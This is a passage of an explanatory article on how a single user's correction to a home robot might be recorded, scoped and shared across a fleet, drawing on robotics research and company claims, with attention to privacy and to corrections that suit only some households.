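# How one user's correction spreads across a robot fleet

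## How a correction to one robot can reach the others

Fleet learning uses what happens to one robot to change how many robots behave. A maker collects recordings from its robots, trains software on them and sends the updated software back to all the robots. Some of the most useful recordings show a person stepping in because the robot got something wrong. If a home robot puts a bread knife in a low drawer and its owner objects, the maker gains a small piece of evidence about where knives should go, which it can use in that kitchen alone or in every kitchen it serves.

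A *correction* is any signal from a person that a robot should have acted differently, such as taking over the controls, a spoken rebuke, an edited setting or a negative rating. If the person takes control and shows the right action, the correction is also an *intervention*, which gives the maker more information than a rebuke, which only marks the mistake. A *fleet* is all the robots that receive software or learned updates from the same source, whoever owns them. Each robot acts through a *policy*, the learned function that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A *shared policy* is a policy that every robot in the fleet runs. A *local adaptation* is a change in behaviour that stays with one household.

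### Three corrections in 10,000 homes

Imagine a fleet in 10,000 homes. In the same week three owners correct their robots:

- "The cast-iron pan does not go in the dishwasher."
- "Keep meat dishes and milk dishes apart."
- "Leave the back door unlocked at night."

The first correction suits most homes that own a cast-iron pan. In any kitchen, a dishwasher strips the baked-on oil that keeps the iron from rusting. A household that disagrees loses little if its robot washes one pan by hand.

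The second suits only some homes. Households that keep kosher separate the two sets of dishes, but in most other kitchens the habit would be a nuisance. If one home in fifty follows the rule, sending it to everyone helps 200 households and misarranges 9,800 kitchens. Confining it to the home where it began leaves 199 other families to teach the same thing themselves. The right *scope*, meaning the set of homes, people, places and situations a correction applies to, is somewhere in between, and the maker can't tell from one owner's remark what it includes.

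The third correction may have a good reason, such as a carer who arrives at six and has no key, or it may come from a careless owner or a visitor with bad intentions. In any of these cases, a maker that spread it would leave the door open in up to 9,999 other households where nobody had asked for that.

The three corrections could look much alike in the robots' logs, because in each case a person stopped one action and asked for another. The logs may not record that one request was based on chemistry, another on religious practice and a third on one family's arrangements.

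### What the robots pass on

A correction can be shared with other robots in three forms. The simplest is an explicit entry, such as a mark on a map, a rule or a row in a lookup table. For the pan, the entry might be "wash cast iron by hand", and every robot would check it before loading the dishwasher. Tesla's cars have shared a list of road objects in this form. People can read an entry, restrict it to certain homes and delete it. But a robot can use an entry only if it recognises the things the entry names, so a robot that cannot tell cast iron from coated aluminium would not benefit from this rule.

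The second form is training data, a recording of the camera images, the robot's movements, the owner's words, and what happened next. A recording keeps context that a one-line rule leaves out. But it doesn't change the other robots until the maker trains a policy on it along with the rest of the collected data, and even then a single recording may have little or no effect.

The third form is a change to the model's weights. The maker trains the network and copies the new weights to each robot, which then behaves differently without consulting any rule. A lesson about grip or balance has to spread this way because nobody can write it down as a table. However, no engineer can simply point to the weights that store a lesson such as keeping the cast-iron pan out of the dishwasher, or be sure in advance that the robots will not also apply it to an enamelled pot that a dishwasher would not hurt.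 To remove the lesson, the maker generally has to go back to an earlier version or train the network again.

Working systems mix these forms, most often by having robots send data to a server, which sends weights back. In federated learning, the devices do the training themselves and send weight changes to the server instead of recordings.

### From shared libraries to shared networks

Roboticists began by sharing knowledge between robots as explicit entries. In 2010 James Kuffner presented the idea of cloud-enabled humanoid robots, which would draw on remote computers and shared stores of knowledge, and the field became known as cloud robotics. RoboEarth, an EU-funded project that ran from December 2009 to November 2013, built a repository of object models, maps and task descriptions that other robots could reuse. Its cloud engine, Rapyuta, let robots run parts of their software on remote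 computers.

The difficulty was that a task description helps a second robot only if that robot can turn "fetch the cup" into movements of its own arm. A related system, KnowRob, existed largely to supply the information that such descriptions leave out. RoboBrain, a later knowledge engine, combined robots' interactions with knowledge bases from the internet. Its builders had to represent uncertainty about whether each stored item was correct, which matters more when the items come from 10,000 kitchens.

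Google's 2016 work moved the sharing into the network. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) described three sets of experiments in which robot arms pooled the data they recorded.

In the first experiment, the arms learned by trial and error to reach for targets and open a door. Each arm held a copy of a network that estimated how valuable an action would be in a given situation. The software added random noise to the chosen actions, so some attempts went slightly better than before and some slightly worse. The arms sent records of their actions and the outcomes to a central server, which used both the good and the bad attempts to improve the network. Each arm took a fresh copy at regular intervals. Learning took a few hours. In the second experiment, the arms prodded household objects in a bin and together trained a model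 to predict what the camera would show after a given movement, though the predicted images were somewhat blurry.

The third comes closest to a correction. An instructor guided each arm by hand to open a different door. Those demonstrations were used to train a single policy on the server, which turned camera images into actions. The arms then practised on their own doors, always using the latest version of the policy, while the instructor moved the doors slightly beyond the positions it could handle. After a couple of hours, the policy could open a door with a handle that none of the arms had encountered. Demonstrations given to one arm helped the others, partly because the doors varied. Later fleet training systems such as SOP also use a loop between the robots and a server.

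These published results support the claim that pooling speeds up the learning of simple physical skills. They are much weaker evidence about the dishes. An engineer still had to write what Levine and colleagues call a detailed objective function, a formula that scores how well the robot did, and pooling worked because the robots in an experiment shared a goal, such as opening a door.

### What makers of home robots claim in 2026

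For home robots, most of the public information comes from the companies that sell them, or from journalists repeating those companies.

When 1X launched its humanoid robot NEO, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) wrote in *NEO Home Robot* that owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it does not know, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". They also promised new abilities with every software update. These statements don't establish whether what a robot learns in one home is passed on to robots in other homes.

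TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's FAQ, according to which data from real-world tasks build NEO's "base intelligence" and owners can opt out. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the Experts are 1X employees in the United States, and each session improves the base model that NEO runs on. In a podcast interview summarised in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, chief executive Bernt Børnich described the same loop, in which a remote operator steps in when the autonomous model fails and the recording is used for retraining. These statements imply, without stating it directly, that an Expert's intervention in one home can change the behaviour of NEOs in others, but they include no figures on how much any session changes.

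According to 1X's product page *NEO Home Robot*, NEO also has a memory that retains information to personalise the owner's experience. So the robot can store a household's habits in its memory, and it also has a base model that improves with data from many homes. A remark about milk dishes would seem to belong in the memory and an Expert's session at the sink in the base model, but the technology doesn't require that division.

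1X's broader claims deserve more caution. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the company says that its Redwood model trains on successes and failures, so that NEO learns "from every interaction". In January, 1X (2026) announced a world model, a video model that generates a picture of the task and converts it into movements. The company claimed that this model lets NEO collect its own data, whereas earlier models depended on human operators. If that is true, human interventions will become a smaller part of what the fleet learns from. SMARTmania reports that the model needs twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement and still has trouble pouring.

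Figure, a Californian rival, advertises its capacity to collect data from its robots. Figure claims that the wireless link in its Figure 03 robot allows the entire fleet to upload terabytes of data for continuous learning, and a company post about its factory calls each new robot "a data-collection engine". A buyer can't learn from these claims about capacity what the company does with a complaint.

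In September 2026, Figure also tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had played no part in training. The robots did three chores: tidying a living room, folding and storing towels, and making beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reported that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a comparable model without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that the robots had practised these tasks elsewhere and that the company held the other training conditions constant. The results come from Figure and have not been independently peer reviewed. They are relevant to sharing because a correction is only worth sending to other homes if the policy works in homes it has never seen. But the gain came from pretraining on human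 behaviour, and the comparison did not test owners' corrections.

Sunday collects training data for its home robot, Memo, before the robot reaches customers. It has shipped thousands of sensor gloves to people it calls Memory Developers, who use them to record chores in their own homes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the first customer trial would involve 50 households in late 2026, and in March Sunday (2026) still planned to begin it that autumn. Until that trial, Sunday can only promise that these recordings will make Memo useful in other people's homes.

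Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, described fleet learning in November when it wrote of its humanoid factory robot AIR: "What one robot learns, the next can use." A human operator controls AIR from its first shift, and the company's software learns from the recordings until the robot can do the job alone, typically within a month.

Home robots are further behind. After interviewing dozens of founders, engineers and researchers in 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the industry mostly buys its data by hiring people to operate robots or to film themselves doing chores. Learning from robots already at work is still largely a goal. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told the newsletter that a robot needs data before it can do useful work, but has to do useful work before its deployment yields good data.

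### Operators and owners

In these accounts, nearly all the people who take control of the robot are skilled staff: Google's instructor, 1X's Experts and Embodied AI's operators. In an early account of its methods, 1X explained that its operations team designs tasks, collects data, trains models, deploys them and gathers more data where they perform poorly. The company found that staff who train models themselves develop a feel for how much a change in the data will change the model's behaviour.

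Owners lack the practice that expert operators have in correcting robots. An owner may call "not like that" from the next room, or fix the shelf himself after the robot has left, and the maker has to guess what was wrong. A study in which a few hundred expert interventions raise a robot's success rate therefore gives little idea of what a few hundred corrections from owners would do. But there are more owners than operators, and they run into situations that no operator would think to stage. Neither Google's experiments nor Figure's trials measure whether the number and variety of owners' corrections make up for their vagueness.

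The bigger gap in studies that use only operators is that they leave out owners' preferences. When two operators fold a towel differently, the maker can choose one fold and instruct them both, and averaging out their disagreement improves the policy. Two owners who fold it differently are both right, so averaging their corrections loses what each was trying to teach. A study with only operators cannot detect that loss because it includes nobody whose household the shared policy could override. It also provides little evidence about corrections made in bad faith, since a maker knows its operators and can dismiss them but may never find out why a user wanted the back door unlocked.

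The first home deployments only partly close the gap. 1X gave its own employees priority for the robots from its first weeks of production, SMARTmania reports, and people who work for a robot company are not typical customers. An owner can also pilot NEO with a phone app and a VR headset, according to the same article. Such a session could give the maker an intervention in much the same form as an Expert's, from someone who is less skilled but knows the house far better. In a kosher kitchen, for example, a skilled Expert loading the dishwasher will mix meat and dairy dishes unless somebody tells him not to.

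## Recording a correction so that others can judge it

The engineer who decides whether a correction should reach other homes was almost certainly not in the kitchen when the owner made it. That engineer, or a program that sorts thousands of corrections, has only what the robot stored. A log that listed only interrupted actions would not show how the correction about the cast-iron pan differs from the one about the milk dishes.

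A usable record includes what the robot sensed and did, including in the seconds before the objection, when the mistake happened. It also includes what the person said or did, and an outcome more precise than "failed". In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught simulated robots the unstated requirements of a workplace or home. They recorded separately whether the motion worked, whether the action was acceptable and whether the whole task succeeded. If a pan slips out of the gripper, for example, the robot should not infer anything about whether pans belong in the dishwasher. In one simulated trial of 120 jobs, their robot physically completed 108, but only 96 of those also met the hidden requirement and the original goal, so a log of completed motions would have counted the other 12 as successes.

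The remaining fields describe the circumstances. The record needs the person's role, because an owner, a guest, a child and a carer don't have the same standing to change how a house runs. It needs the place, because a rule about the kitchen may make no sense in the garage, and the software version, because a newer release may already have fixed the mistake. It also needs any local adaptation active at the time. If the owner had told the robot a month earlier to put everything on the hob into the dishwasher after dinner, the robot would have loaded the pan because of that instruction, and the shared policy might not have caused the mistake.

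A complete record for the pan, with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensed before the objection | Ten seconds of camera images; object labelled "frying pan", material unknown; 2.3 kg in the gripper |
| Robot's action | Carried the pan from the hob to the dishwasher and began lowering it onto the bottom rack |
| Outcome | Motion: working until the owner stopped it. Action: unacceptable. Whole task (clear the kitchen): unfinished |
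| Person's words | "Not in there. The cast-iron pan does not go in the dishwasher." |
| Person's action | Took the pan from the gripper and washed it by hand |
| Question and answer | "Only this pan?" "No, anything cast iron. It rusts." |
| Person's role | Adult owner, recognised by voice |
| Place and time | Home 4127, kitchen, Tuesday, 19:42 |
| Software | Policy 8.3, object-recognition model 5.1 |
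| Local adaptation in force | "Pots and pans go on the bottom rack" (same owner, three weeks earlier) |
| Permission | Owner allows upload of the text and of images cropped to the pan |

From this record, an engineer can see that the local adaptation explains the choice of rack but not the choice of dishwasher, so the fault probably lies in the shared policy. The engineer can also see that the robot never identified the material. A rule about cast iron won't help this robot until its object recognition improves.

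### X Development's correction instance

X Development, an Alphabet company that works on experimental technology, holds a patent on such a record. Hudson and Yamparala (2021) call it a "correction instance" in *Determining and utilizing corrections to robot actions*. In their main example, a robot unloading a dishwasher announces each object as it picks it up, so that people nearby can catch its mistakes. When the robot says it is grabbing the plate, the user answers, "that's not a plate, it's a bowl".

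The robot's software can recognise a correction from words such as "no" or "not", or because the user's label differs from its own. Pressing an error button or grabbing the robot can also count as a correction. If the user says the object is a bowl, the robot first changes its own plan and puts the object where bowls go. It then assembles the correction instance, which contains several images of the object from different angles, an identifier for the object, the wrong label, the right label and an identifier for the neural network that chose the wrong label. The images can come from a running log of recent sensor data, so they can show what happened before the user spoke.

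The robot sends all this to remote computers, which turn each image into a training example. The image is the input, and the desired output is "bowl", "not a plate" or both. The next round of training uses these examples along with those from other robots. The revised network may take hours, days or weeks to arrive, and the robots can keep using the old one until then.

When a rebuke is vague, the robot asks for more detail. After "not like that", for example, it can ask the user to show it how to pick up the object correctly, then let its arm go slack so that the user can guide it. The correction instance then includes the demonstrated grip as well.

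The patent describes a method and reports no experiment. Its dishwasher example also concerns a fact that is the same in every home, that an object is a bowl, so the record doesn't need the speaker's role or the household's habits. The pan fits this format poorly because the robot correctly called it a frying pan, so there is no wrong label to replace.

### One rebuke, several rules

Suppose the owner had said only "Not in there" and walked off. She might have meant just this pan, all cast iron or all pans. Or she might have meant "not now", because she needed that pan for lunch. All four readings fit her words equally well, but they have very different consequences for the other 9,999 homes.

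Zhang and colleagues call this the question of a correction's "reach". In their example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. Once somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable if the rule is about the laptop but not if it is about the edge.

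Physical corrections are just as ambiguous, since a push on a robot's arm can change its height, its tilt and its distance from the laptop at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier remedy in which the robot updates only the feature that changed most. In the paper's own method, the person moves an object instead of correcting the robot's motion, so if they move the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop.

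Asking is the more direct remedy, and the rule learner in CRAFT shows how much an answer helps. If the four readings of "Not in there" each start with a weight of 25%, the rebuke leaves those weights unchanged, because all four rules predict it. After each verdict, the learner multiplies the weight of every rule that predicted it by 0.95 and of every other rule by 0.05, then rescales the weights to total 100%. If the robot asks about a second cast-iron pan and the owner says no, "all cast iron" and "all pans" rise to 47.5% each. If it then asks about a steel pan and she says that one can go in, "all cast iron" rises to 86%. Two short questions are nearly enough to identify the right rule, provided that it was among the original four.

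Each question also uses up some of the owner's patience. CRAFT's robots ask only when the estimated chance that their best option is acceptable lies between 25% and 75%, and at most three times in a run of 36 scored jobs. With these questions allowed, the rate of wrong actions fell from 12.4 to 11.1 per 100 jobs in new situations and from 6.9 to 5.2 in recurring ones. These gains are modest, and the people answering the questions were simulated.

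Real people can misunderstand a question. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) warn that a question chosen only for how well it separates the possibilities may be hard to answer, and that a doubtful answer leads to more questions. Their robot therefore also selects questions based on how easily a person can answer them.

The timing of the robot's questions also matters. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home, with a robot asking about their belongings either during the task or afterwards. Participants reported less need to reconstruct the context when the robot asked during the task, and 11 of the 18 ranked this first, ahead of later questions and of teaching on their own initiative. Others found the interruptions annoying or preferred to wait, and overall workload did not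 differ significantly. For the pan, this favours asking while the owner is still holding it.

A system can also infer the rule from a fuller recording. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) recorded the moments before a person took over a robot arm, the person's movements, the moments after the robot resumed control, and the person's explanation of the reason in words. Both the movements and the explanation are useful, because a recording of someone steering a mug around a coffee machine does not show whether the height, tilt or clearance mattered, and "keep clear of the machine" gives no distances.

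A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, uses the combination to generate a rule for when the correction applies and what to penalise. Software then tests the rule against the recording. The rule must score the moments before the takeover worse than the person's own movements, and it must trigger at least once before the takeover. If the rule fails either test, the model revises it, up to a set number of attempts.

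With three to six corrections per task on a real arm, the robot completed 61.0% of the task on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. But a rule can pass both tests and still not be what the person meant. The rules also describe positions and shapes, and don't explicitly cover physical properties that the robot cannot observe. A recording of the owner lifting her iron pan out of the rack would not show that the iron rusts, so she has to say so.

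### DROC: a remark becomes a stored statement

An influential attempt to turn such remarks into reusable knowledge dates from 2023. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, built a system called DROC around GPT-4, then a leading language model. No part of it retrains a network. It works in four steps:

1. **Plan.** The language model breaks an instruction such as "put the scissors in the top drawer" into smaller tasks and writes code for each.
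2. **Respond.** When a person interrupts, the model decides whether the complaint concerns the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or the movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). It then rewrites the plan or the code. For a remark like "keep going", it first looks up the previous exchange.
3. **Distil.** Once the task or plan is complete, the model reviews the exchange and works out what could help with similar tasks later. It may save a general statement, such as that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time, or a number, such as how far to pull a drawer.
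4. **Retrieve.** Given a new task, the model picks out past tasks with a similar meaning. Where wording isn't enough, the system compares images, so that a drawer with a horizontal handle does not get the grip for a knob. The retrieved knowledge goes into the prompt for the new plan or code.

The researchers tested corrections to plans in seven scenarios on a tabletop robot arm. Each scenario began with a training task, in which the person corrected the robot, and went on to a new task where the same knowledge applied. The comparison system also retrieved past experience, but it retrieved the old plans as they stood, without distilling anything from them. The average number of corrections on the new tasks was:

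| Kind of knowledge | DROC | Saved plans, not distilled |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| State of the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Distilled statements did better than saved plans in every row, but Zha and colleagues ran each scenario only three times, so a few more or fewer interruptions would noticeably change the averages. The table also doesn't compare retrieval with having no memory. The closest evidence comes from separate tests of physical skills such as opening drawers, where DROC needed fewer corrections than a version that started with no history. Three of the paper's authors, not ordinary users, gave the corrections in those tests.

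A fleet record would also have to add the speaker, the place and the date to statements like those DROC stores. Three of DROC's statements are that the user wants stationery in the white drawer, that the white shelf is full, and that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time. The first applies to one person, the second only until somebody takes a book off the shelf, and the third to every robot with the same single arm. DROC files its knowledge under the name of the task. That works on one laboratory table with one user at a time, but an engineer who received the three statements from a stranger's home would need the added details to tell when each one applies.

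### CorrectVLA: a sentence becomes a nudge

DROC rewrites plans and code, but many newer robots have no written plan to edit. They run on a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how much one sentence could help such a robot without retraining. They call their method CorrectVLA.

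A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction of movement, a size (slightly, more or much) and a time window. On every later attempt at the task, the software adds the same small push in that direction to the network's commands. The push rises from zero and returns to zero within the window, and the network does the rest of the task by itself.

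After researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, corrections raised its successes at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 in 30 attempts to 30 in 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Each correction took between 40 and 80 seconds to write. The arm never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes in 30 attempts, with or without a correction.

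In simulation, retrying with a correction succeeded after 65 of 139 failures on tasks like those in the network's training and after 33 of 328 failures on unfamiliar instructions. The researchers did not compare this with retrying without a correction, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

The method can fix a mistake only when the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far, too little or too weakly. Such mistakes made up 22% to 23% of the failing instructions for the two networks that Kwon and colleagues examined. More often, the robot misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object. The mistake with the pan is different from all of these, because the robot moved correctly and no push can convey "not cast iron".

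A correction in this form is also risky to share without its context. The simulated figures count retries only after a failure, but when the researchers replayed one correction on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures and made 8 of the 41 successes fail. A push that compensates for one robot's badly placed base could likewise cause failures in robots that stand in the right place. An engineer could foresee that only if the record included the robot's position and software version. The researchers also wrote all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show whether owners could judge "a little" as well as they did. The network doesn't learn from the correction, so each new task or change of surroundings needs another one.

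### What leaves the home

A correction record with enough detail for a stranger to judge can also reveal details of someone's home. In Hudson and Yamparala's method, the robot sends the correction instance once it has assembled it, without a separate step for anyone to consent. Two of the options they describe would limit what the robot collects. It can upload only when it detects a correction, and its microphone can listen for corrections only after a wake word or a button press. But a correction can also record other people. For example, if the robot misses a fork on the table, it can ask the user to point at the fork and then photograph the gesture, along with anyone sitting there.

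Hu and colleagues capture much more context. The user wears smart glasses that share a first-person view with the robot, and the system also receives information about the household, including how its members are related. This helps the robot work out whose mug it is holding, but the glasses also record every guest the wearer looks at.

The owner's consent doesn't cover everyone the robot records. 1X lets owners opt out of data collection, according to its FAQ as reported by TechRadar, but a dinner guest has no such setting, and a child may not understand what a robot keeps. A maker could store the full record on the robot, remove faces and other voices, and upload only the text and an image of the object. It could also show the owner what it plans to send and leave out corrections from children and visitors unless the owner confirms them. If a household can later ask the maker to delete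 its contribution, the maker has to keep some link between the record and the home.

The correction about the pan loses little when its context is removed, because "anything cast iron, it rusts" makes sense without a picture of the kitchen. Sometimes removing context even makes a correction more useful. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) pool spoken corrections from several users. Their software rewrites an instruction to move to particular coordinates as "move to the door handle", which would also work on another door.

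The same software later groups related corrections and removes repetitive or contradictory ones. That is reasonable when people are explaining how to open a toaster, but the software could discard a kosher family's rule about milk dishes as a mistake unless the record showed that the conflicting corrections came from different homes. Recording the reason for the rule would explain the conflict, but it would also reveal the family's religion.

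The request to leave the back door unlocked is even harder to record. The reason, "The carer comes at six and has no key", makes the request reasonable, but it also reveals to anyone who reads the record that someone in the house needs care and that the door is unlocked all night. If the robot uploads the request without the reason, the engineer sees only that a user wants a door left unlocked.

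## Deciding whether a correction suits one household or all

Even with a complete record, the engineer still has to decide which households a correction should apply to. It might apply to one kitchen, every kitchen, or only the 200 that keep kosher. The quickest way to decide is to look at the kind of lesson the correction contains.

### Sorting corrections by type

Most of what owners tell a home robot falls into five types. A *norm* here means a rule about what is acceptable or expected, not a fact or a motor skill.

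| Type | Example | Starting scope |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fact | "Cast iron rusts in the dishwasher." | Every home with such a pan |
| Motor skill | "Hold the mug by its body, not its handle." | Every robot with the same kind of hand |
| Safety rule | "Turn the pan handles in, away from the edge of the hob." | Every home |
| Social norm | "Knock before you go into a bedroom." | Homes that follow the norm |
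| Taste | "Fold the towels in thirds." | One household |

Facts and skills carry over well between households because iron rusts and mugs slip the same way everywhere. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), success at folding clothes rose from 83% when four robots pooled their experience to 98% when sixteen did. Norms and tastes depend on who lives in the home, so corrections about them start with a narrower scope.

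By this test, the correction about the pan goes to every home that owns one. The rule about milk dishes is a norm, so it goes only to homes that follow it. The back-door request concerns safety, but it removes a protection instead of adding one, and the reason for it, a carer without a key, applies to only one family. The request therefore stays in that home, even before anyone checks whether the speaker meant harm.

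The test fails when a safety rule depends on the residents. "Keep the bleach on the top shelf" protects a toddler but puts the bleach out of reach of someone in a wheelchair. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about household tasks and recorded a remark that the robot should never operate the stove because it is a serious fire hazard. An engineer who classified that as a safety rule and shared it would stop every robot in the fleet from cooking, including for people who dislike cooking, as one interviewee did.

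Tastes can also be nearly universal. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 adults how fixed a place each of 15 common objects had in their homes. Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets scored highest. If an owner tells the robot to put the toothbrush back in the bathroom, the engineer can safely assume most other owners would want the same. People agree less about other objects. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) had 372 people judge which surfaces and pieces of furniture suited various household objects, and found more agreement about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

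A correction can also belong to several types at once. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, trace people's arrangements to four considerations: what fits the space, what is easy to reach, which things belong together, and where people would expect to find them. An owner who objects to a bread knife in a low drawer may have any of these in mind, or may want to keep the knife away from a small child. So the type gives the engineer only a first guess at how many homes a correction suits.

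### How many homes must agree

Suppose that a correction suits a share *q* of the other homes in the fleet. Each of those homes gains an amount *B* from receiving it, and each of the rest loses an amount *C*. Sharing pays when the total gain exceeds the total loss:

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If an unwanted change harms a household four times as much as a wanted one helps, then *C* = 4*B* and the threshold is 0.8, so the correction has to suit at least four homes in five.

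The threshold depends on how much suited homes gain and unsuited homes lose. If a household that disagrees with washing the iron pan by hand loses only a quarter of what each other household gains, the threshold falls to 0.2. The rule about milk dishes suits one home in fifty, so sharing it with everyone would do more good than harm only if each kosher family gained more than 49 times what each other family lost. If leaving a back door unlocked harms an unsuited home 1,000 times as much as it benefits a suited one, the threshold is 0.999, and sharing that correction would do net harm if it were wrong for more than about ten of the 10,000 homes.

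The maker has to estimate *q* from the homes it has heard from. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. If *s* of *n* randomly chosen homes then agree with the correction, the expected value of *q* is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

| Homes that agree | Expected *q* | Chance that *q* exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
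| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 68% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | Over 99% |

With a threshold of 0.8, a correction from one home stays local. Agreement from nine homes out of ten is just enough to justify sharing it, with an expected gain of about a sixth of *B* per home. But there is about a one-in-three chance that the true share of homes that agree is below 0.8 and the change does more harm than good. Since the change would reach thousands of homes, it makes sense to ask another 90 first.

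A uniform prior ignores what the engineer knows about iron and towels. The sorting test helps here because the maker can look up how earlier corrections of each type turned out. Suppose the maker starts by treating a physical fact as if 18 of 20 homes had already agreed with it, and a taste as if only 4 of 20 had. After one new correction, the expected *q* is 0.87 for the pan and 0.26 for the towels, so a single owner's correction is enough for the pan to pass the threshold.

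Owners can also lower the threshold if the robot lets them easily undo a shared change. If a household can stop an unwanted habit with one sentence, and the robot remembers that through later updates, *C* might fall from 4*B* to half of *B*. The threshold then drops from 0.8 to one third, and even a single correction passes.

That argument can justify sharing too much. An override helps only after somebody notices the problem, and nobody may notice an unlocked door until morning. Easy correction also lowers *B*, because an owner who can undo a habit in one sentence can usually teach it in one. If teaching and undoing each take one sentence and nothing else is at stake, *B* equals *C* and the threshold is one half. Even easy corrections add up. If a robot receives 60 shared changes a year and a third of them don't suit the household, its owner has 20 to undo.

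The size of *C* also depends on what counts as a loss. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people descriptions of domestic situations involving a companion robot, such as a user who is upset but busy working. There were 210 situations in all. Participants chose the behaviour they would most like and marked others as appropriate or inappropriate. On average, the most popular first choice in a situation drew 51.5% of the votes, far below 0.8.

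A behaviour that is not someone's first choice may still be acceptable to them. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, answer as 16 different personalities and took its most frequent choice in each situation. That choice matched a participant's own first choice in 41.0% of cases, but participants had marked it as inappropriate in only 11.7%. A robot maker will therefore find far more disagreement if it asks "Is this what you would choose?" than if it asks "Would this be all right?", and the second question is often more relevant to a default setting. The researchers built the situations to have several plausible answers, so neither percentage estimates how often ordinary households disagree.

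### Counting the people who do not object

The estimates of *q* above assume that the maker hears from a random sample of homes, but corrections come only from people who saw what the robot did, minded it and spoke up.

Suppose that 120 households have told their robots not to put iron pans in the dishwasher. Estimating *q* from these objections requires knowing the *exposure*, the number of homes where the robot loaded an iron pan and somebody saw it. If that happened in 500 homes, 24% of the exposed households objected. Counting only the households that mentioned the subject would give 100%, and counting the whole fleet of 10,000 would give 1.2%. Both figures are wrong because they ignore exposure.

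Some people mind but don't say so. If half of those who mind say so, 240 of the 500 households mind, and *q* is 48%. If only a quarter say so, 480 mind, and *q* is 96%. With a threshold of 0.8, the maker should keep the correction local in the first case and share it in the second. The maker can't tell from the corrections alone which case is true, so it has to ask a random sample of the exposed households, including those that never complained, whether they mind.

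A robot can also reduce the bias by asking what is allowed before anything goes wrong. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a Pepper robot entering a new type of scene asked its human partner which actions were obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Such answers include approval, which a log of complaints leaves out.

The records also need a separate value for "no evidence". *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) proposed a format in which each source marks a norm as true, false or unknown and has a weight for its reliability. A household without an iron pan would count as unknown. A household that watched the robot load the pan and said nothing gives weak evidence that it doesn't mind, so the maker could reduce its weight.

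Treating silence as agreement also causes errors. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred norms by watching others. They usually found the real norms but also inferred many that didn't exist, partly because people can comply with a prohibition by accident. For example, a family may never leave shoes on the stairs but have no rule about it.

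Repeated corrections also distort the count. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that when they train a language model's preference scorer on pooled data, users contribute in proportion to how much data they supply. If corrections were pooled the same way, an owner who corrects the towels 50 times would outweigh 49 households that each did so once. To estimate *q*, the maker should count each home once per situation. The repeat corrections still matter because they suggest that the owner cares a great deal or that the robot has failed to learn.

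One answer from one person is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues showed participants one of their situations twice, and 56 of 99 picked a different first choice the second time. The researchers could not tell whether these people had changed their minds or stopped paying attention. A correction about something as settled as rust is probably more stable than a choice between comforting someone and leaving them alone, but the maker should still confirm it before applying it in other homes.

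The bias in complaints reverses after an update. If 300 households object to knives in a drawer and the maker has every robot put them on the worktop instead, the households that liked the drawer now have a reason to object. A maker that acted only on complaints could keep switching between the two.

### Letting the data show what varies

A maker can measure which parts of a learned model differ between users, rather than assign each correction a type. Nakanoya, Im and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Personalized Federated Learning of Driver Prediction Models for Autonomous Driving*, using models that predict how a human driver will react to a self-driving car. They used federated learning, so each vehicle kept its own recordings.

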